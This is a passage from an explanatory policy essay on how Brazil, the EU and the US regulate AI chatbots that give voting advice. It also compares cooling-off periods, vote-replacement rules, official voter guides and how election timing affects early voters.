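Even with perfect compliance, the ban would deprive some voters of useful help. Erikson argues that a blanket ban ignores what chatbots can do for voters who know little about politics, and prefers independent audits of the advice. Voters probably lose the most in the races for federal and state deputy, where Brazilians in many states choose among hundreds of candidates. A voter can still ask for facts about a few names, but an assistant that narrows the list to those who share her priorities is arguably suggesting candidates. But these are also the races where the same error, repeated to many voters, could most easily change who wins.

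### What EU law requires

The European Union has no comparable ban. Three laws cover parts of the problem:

| Law | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce risks to elections | August 2023 for the first designated services |
| AI Act, powerful general-purpose models | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | August 2, 2025; the Commission can enforce this from August 2, 2026 |
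| AI Act, chatbots | People must know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | August 2, 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, documentation and human oversight | Originally August 2, 2026; in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest |
| Political advertising regulation | Labels that show who paid and whether the ad was targeted | October 10, 2025 |

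The Digital Services Act's election duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature exceeds that threshold, as OpenAI reported about 120 million such users in 2025. The main obstacle, as Simon explains, is that chatbots are hard to classify as search engines, because they find information as a search engine does but also write a personal answer. Even if the law treats the search feature as a search engine, it is less clear what applies when the model answers from its training alone.

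The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems "intended to be used for influencing" an election or how people vote. Some researchers think chatbots that give voting advice could qualify, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien. The word "intended" makes this doubtful for a general-purpose assistant, since its developer can say it built the product for general use. A tool that someone builds on Claude to recommend parties fits the definition much more clearly. A strict reading of "intended" could therefore put heavier duties on a small voting tool with checked sources than on a general-purpose assistant that far more people use.

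The advertising regulation generally covers messages that somebody pays for or that form part of a campaign. It would apply if a party paid to appear in a chatbot's answers, but not if the chatbot recommended the party without payment. Erikson notes that major platforms responded to the regulation by no longer accepting political advertising in the EU. If lawmakers imposed similarly demanding duties on voting advice, companies might make their assistants refuse to give it.

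### American laws on deceptive content

More than two dozen American states have laws on deepfakes in elections, and many of them apply only for a set number of days before a vote. The period is 30 days in Texas and 90 in Michigan. In 2024, California passed two laws with a 120-day period. One banned distributing materially deceptive content about candidates, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it.

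A federal judge struck down both California laws in August 2025. He found that the first violated the constitutional protection of free speech and that the second conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Narrower laws in other states may still be upheld, but these rulings show that a time limit doesn't by itself make a broad restriction on political speech lawful.

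The laws would do little about assistants in any case, because they mostly target realistic images, audio and video that make someone appear to say or do something they didn't. An assistant's false written claim that a judge was reprimanded could reduce that judge's vote just as much, but the laws usually wouldn't cover it. Section 230 may not protect an AI company in such a case, since the company's own system wrote the words, but courts haven't settled the question.

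### Taking a decision back

Consumer law often gives buyers a cooling-off period in which they can cancel without a reason. In the EU, people who buy online, by phone or at their door usually have 14 days. American federal rules give three business days for many sales at a buyer's home, but not for online purchases. The EU right doesn't cover some purchases, such as a hotel room booked for particular dates, so a traveler who books because of a countdown timer has to rely on the hotel's own cancellation terms.

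People seem to rarely use these rights after high-pressure sales. When the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed sellers for a 2014 study, most said that few or no customers cancelled. Most buyers may have been satisfied, but some may not have understood the right, and others may have put off using it until it expired. A buyer who has just defended a purchase to her family may also be reluctant to admit a mistake. The right may still protect buyers even if few use it, since a salesperson who knows that customers can cancel has less reason to pressure them.

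A delay before the final step avoids some of these problems, because the person doesn't have to act to benefit from it. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer if they have good reason to suspect fraud. A voter with a mail ballot can create a similar delay by filling it in, leaving it overnight and checking one or two facts before she sends it.

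Some election systems let voters change a vote they have already sent. In Estonia, people can vote online more than once during the early voting period, and only the last vote counts. Swedes who vote early can vote again at their own polling station on election day. Michigan lets voters cancel a returned mail ballot up to a cutoff date. Officials can replace or cancel a vote without reading it because the sealed or encrypted vote stays linked to the voter until they separate the two for counting. But a voter who trusted a wrong answer must first discover the mistake.

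### Public alternatives to a chatbot's advice

Governments can also offer voters a better source of information. On September 23, 2026, 11 days before the first round, Brazil's electoral court launched its own AI assistant, ChatVote, on its website (Peduzzi, *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações sobre eleições*, 2026). It answers questions about voting, absence, poll workers and election rules (iG, *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações das eleições*, 2026). A tool like this can prevent the most damaging factual errors if its answers are reliable. It doesn't help voters choose a candidate, and an electoral court could hardly recommend one in an election it oversees.

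Official information inside ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini will probably help more voters than a separate official website, because it reaches them when they ask a question in an app they already use. Both are worth having, because the companies control what appears in their apps and could remove the official information, while the website would still be available.

Public warnings are cheap, but their effect is uncertain. About a week before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority told voters not to rely on chatbots. Joost van der Burgt of the authority wants chatbots to refuse voting advice as they refuse help with making weapons. It is unknown how many voters heard the warning or changed their behavior. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a warning halved AI persuasion, but it appeared right before the conversation. A voter who reads about a warning in the news may have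 forgotten it by the time she opens a chatbot days later. Demand for voting advice from chatbots is already considerable. Erikson reports that before the British local elections of May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to it.

Voting advice applications are the strongest alternative where they exist, because they match voters with parties or candidates as well as providing facts. People used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat more than 20 million times before the 2025 election. The users of these applications are mainly educated and politically interested, and adding explanations could help reach other voters. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a chatbot that explains difficult terms in a Dutch application, using answers written by researchers rather than generated by AI. Jianlong Zhu found that participants without a university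 education were more likely to enjoy using a similar chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards, although feeling better informed doesn't necessarily mean they chose well.

Simon proposes that assistants send voters to such tools unless their own advice meets high standards of accuracy and consistency. That would work well for a Dutch parliamentary election, but not for a race between two nonpartisan judges who have published no positions to compare with a voter's own. For that race, a public voter guide with each candidate's experience and disciplinary record would be more useful, especially in a format that an assistant can read and quote.

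### Voters who don't wait for Election Day

Brazil has no early or postal voting, so a rule for the last 72 hours covers the same period for every voter. The table shows how different safeguards would apply to an American election on November 3, in which officials send the first ballots on September 19 and one voter mails hers on October 10.

| Safeguard | When it starts | Does it help her? |
|---|---|---|
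| French-style silence | November 2 | No |
| Brazilian 72-hour ban on new synthetic content | October 31 | No |
| Dutch-style warning, eight days before | October 26 | No |
| Texas-style deepfake law, 30 days | October 4 | Yes, but not someone who voted in September |
| Michigan-style deepfake law, 90 days | August 5 | Yes |
| Brazilian ban on AI recommendations | Always in force | Yes, but she also loses good advice |
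| Right to replace a returned ballot | When she returns it | Only if she finds the error before the cutoff |
| Official information and voter guides | When officials publish them | Only if they are ready when her ballot arrives |

A week before Election Day in 2024, tens of millions of Americans had already voted by mail or in person. A silence period in the last three days would have come too late for all of them. A period long enough to cover the first ballots would last more than six weeks, which American courts would reject and few voters would want.

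Lawmakers can instead start restrictions when voting begins. Minnesota amended its deepfake law in 2024 so that its ban before a general election starts with absentee voting. Duties that don't restrict speech can start even earlier with little downside. If an election office publishes its voter guide a week before the first ballots go out, the guide can help both a voter who casts her ballot in September and one who uses her phone to ask about two judges on the last evening.
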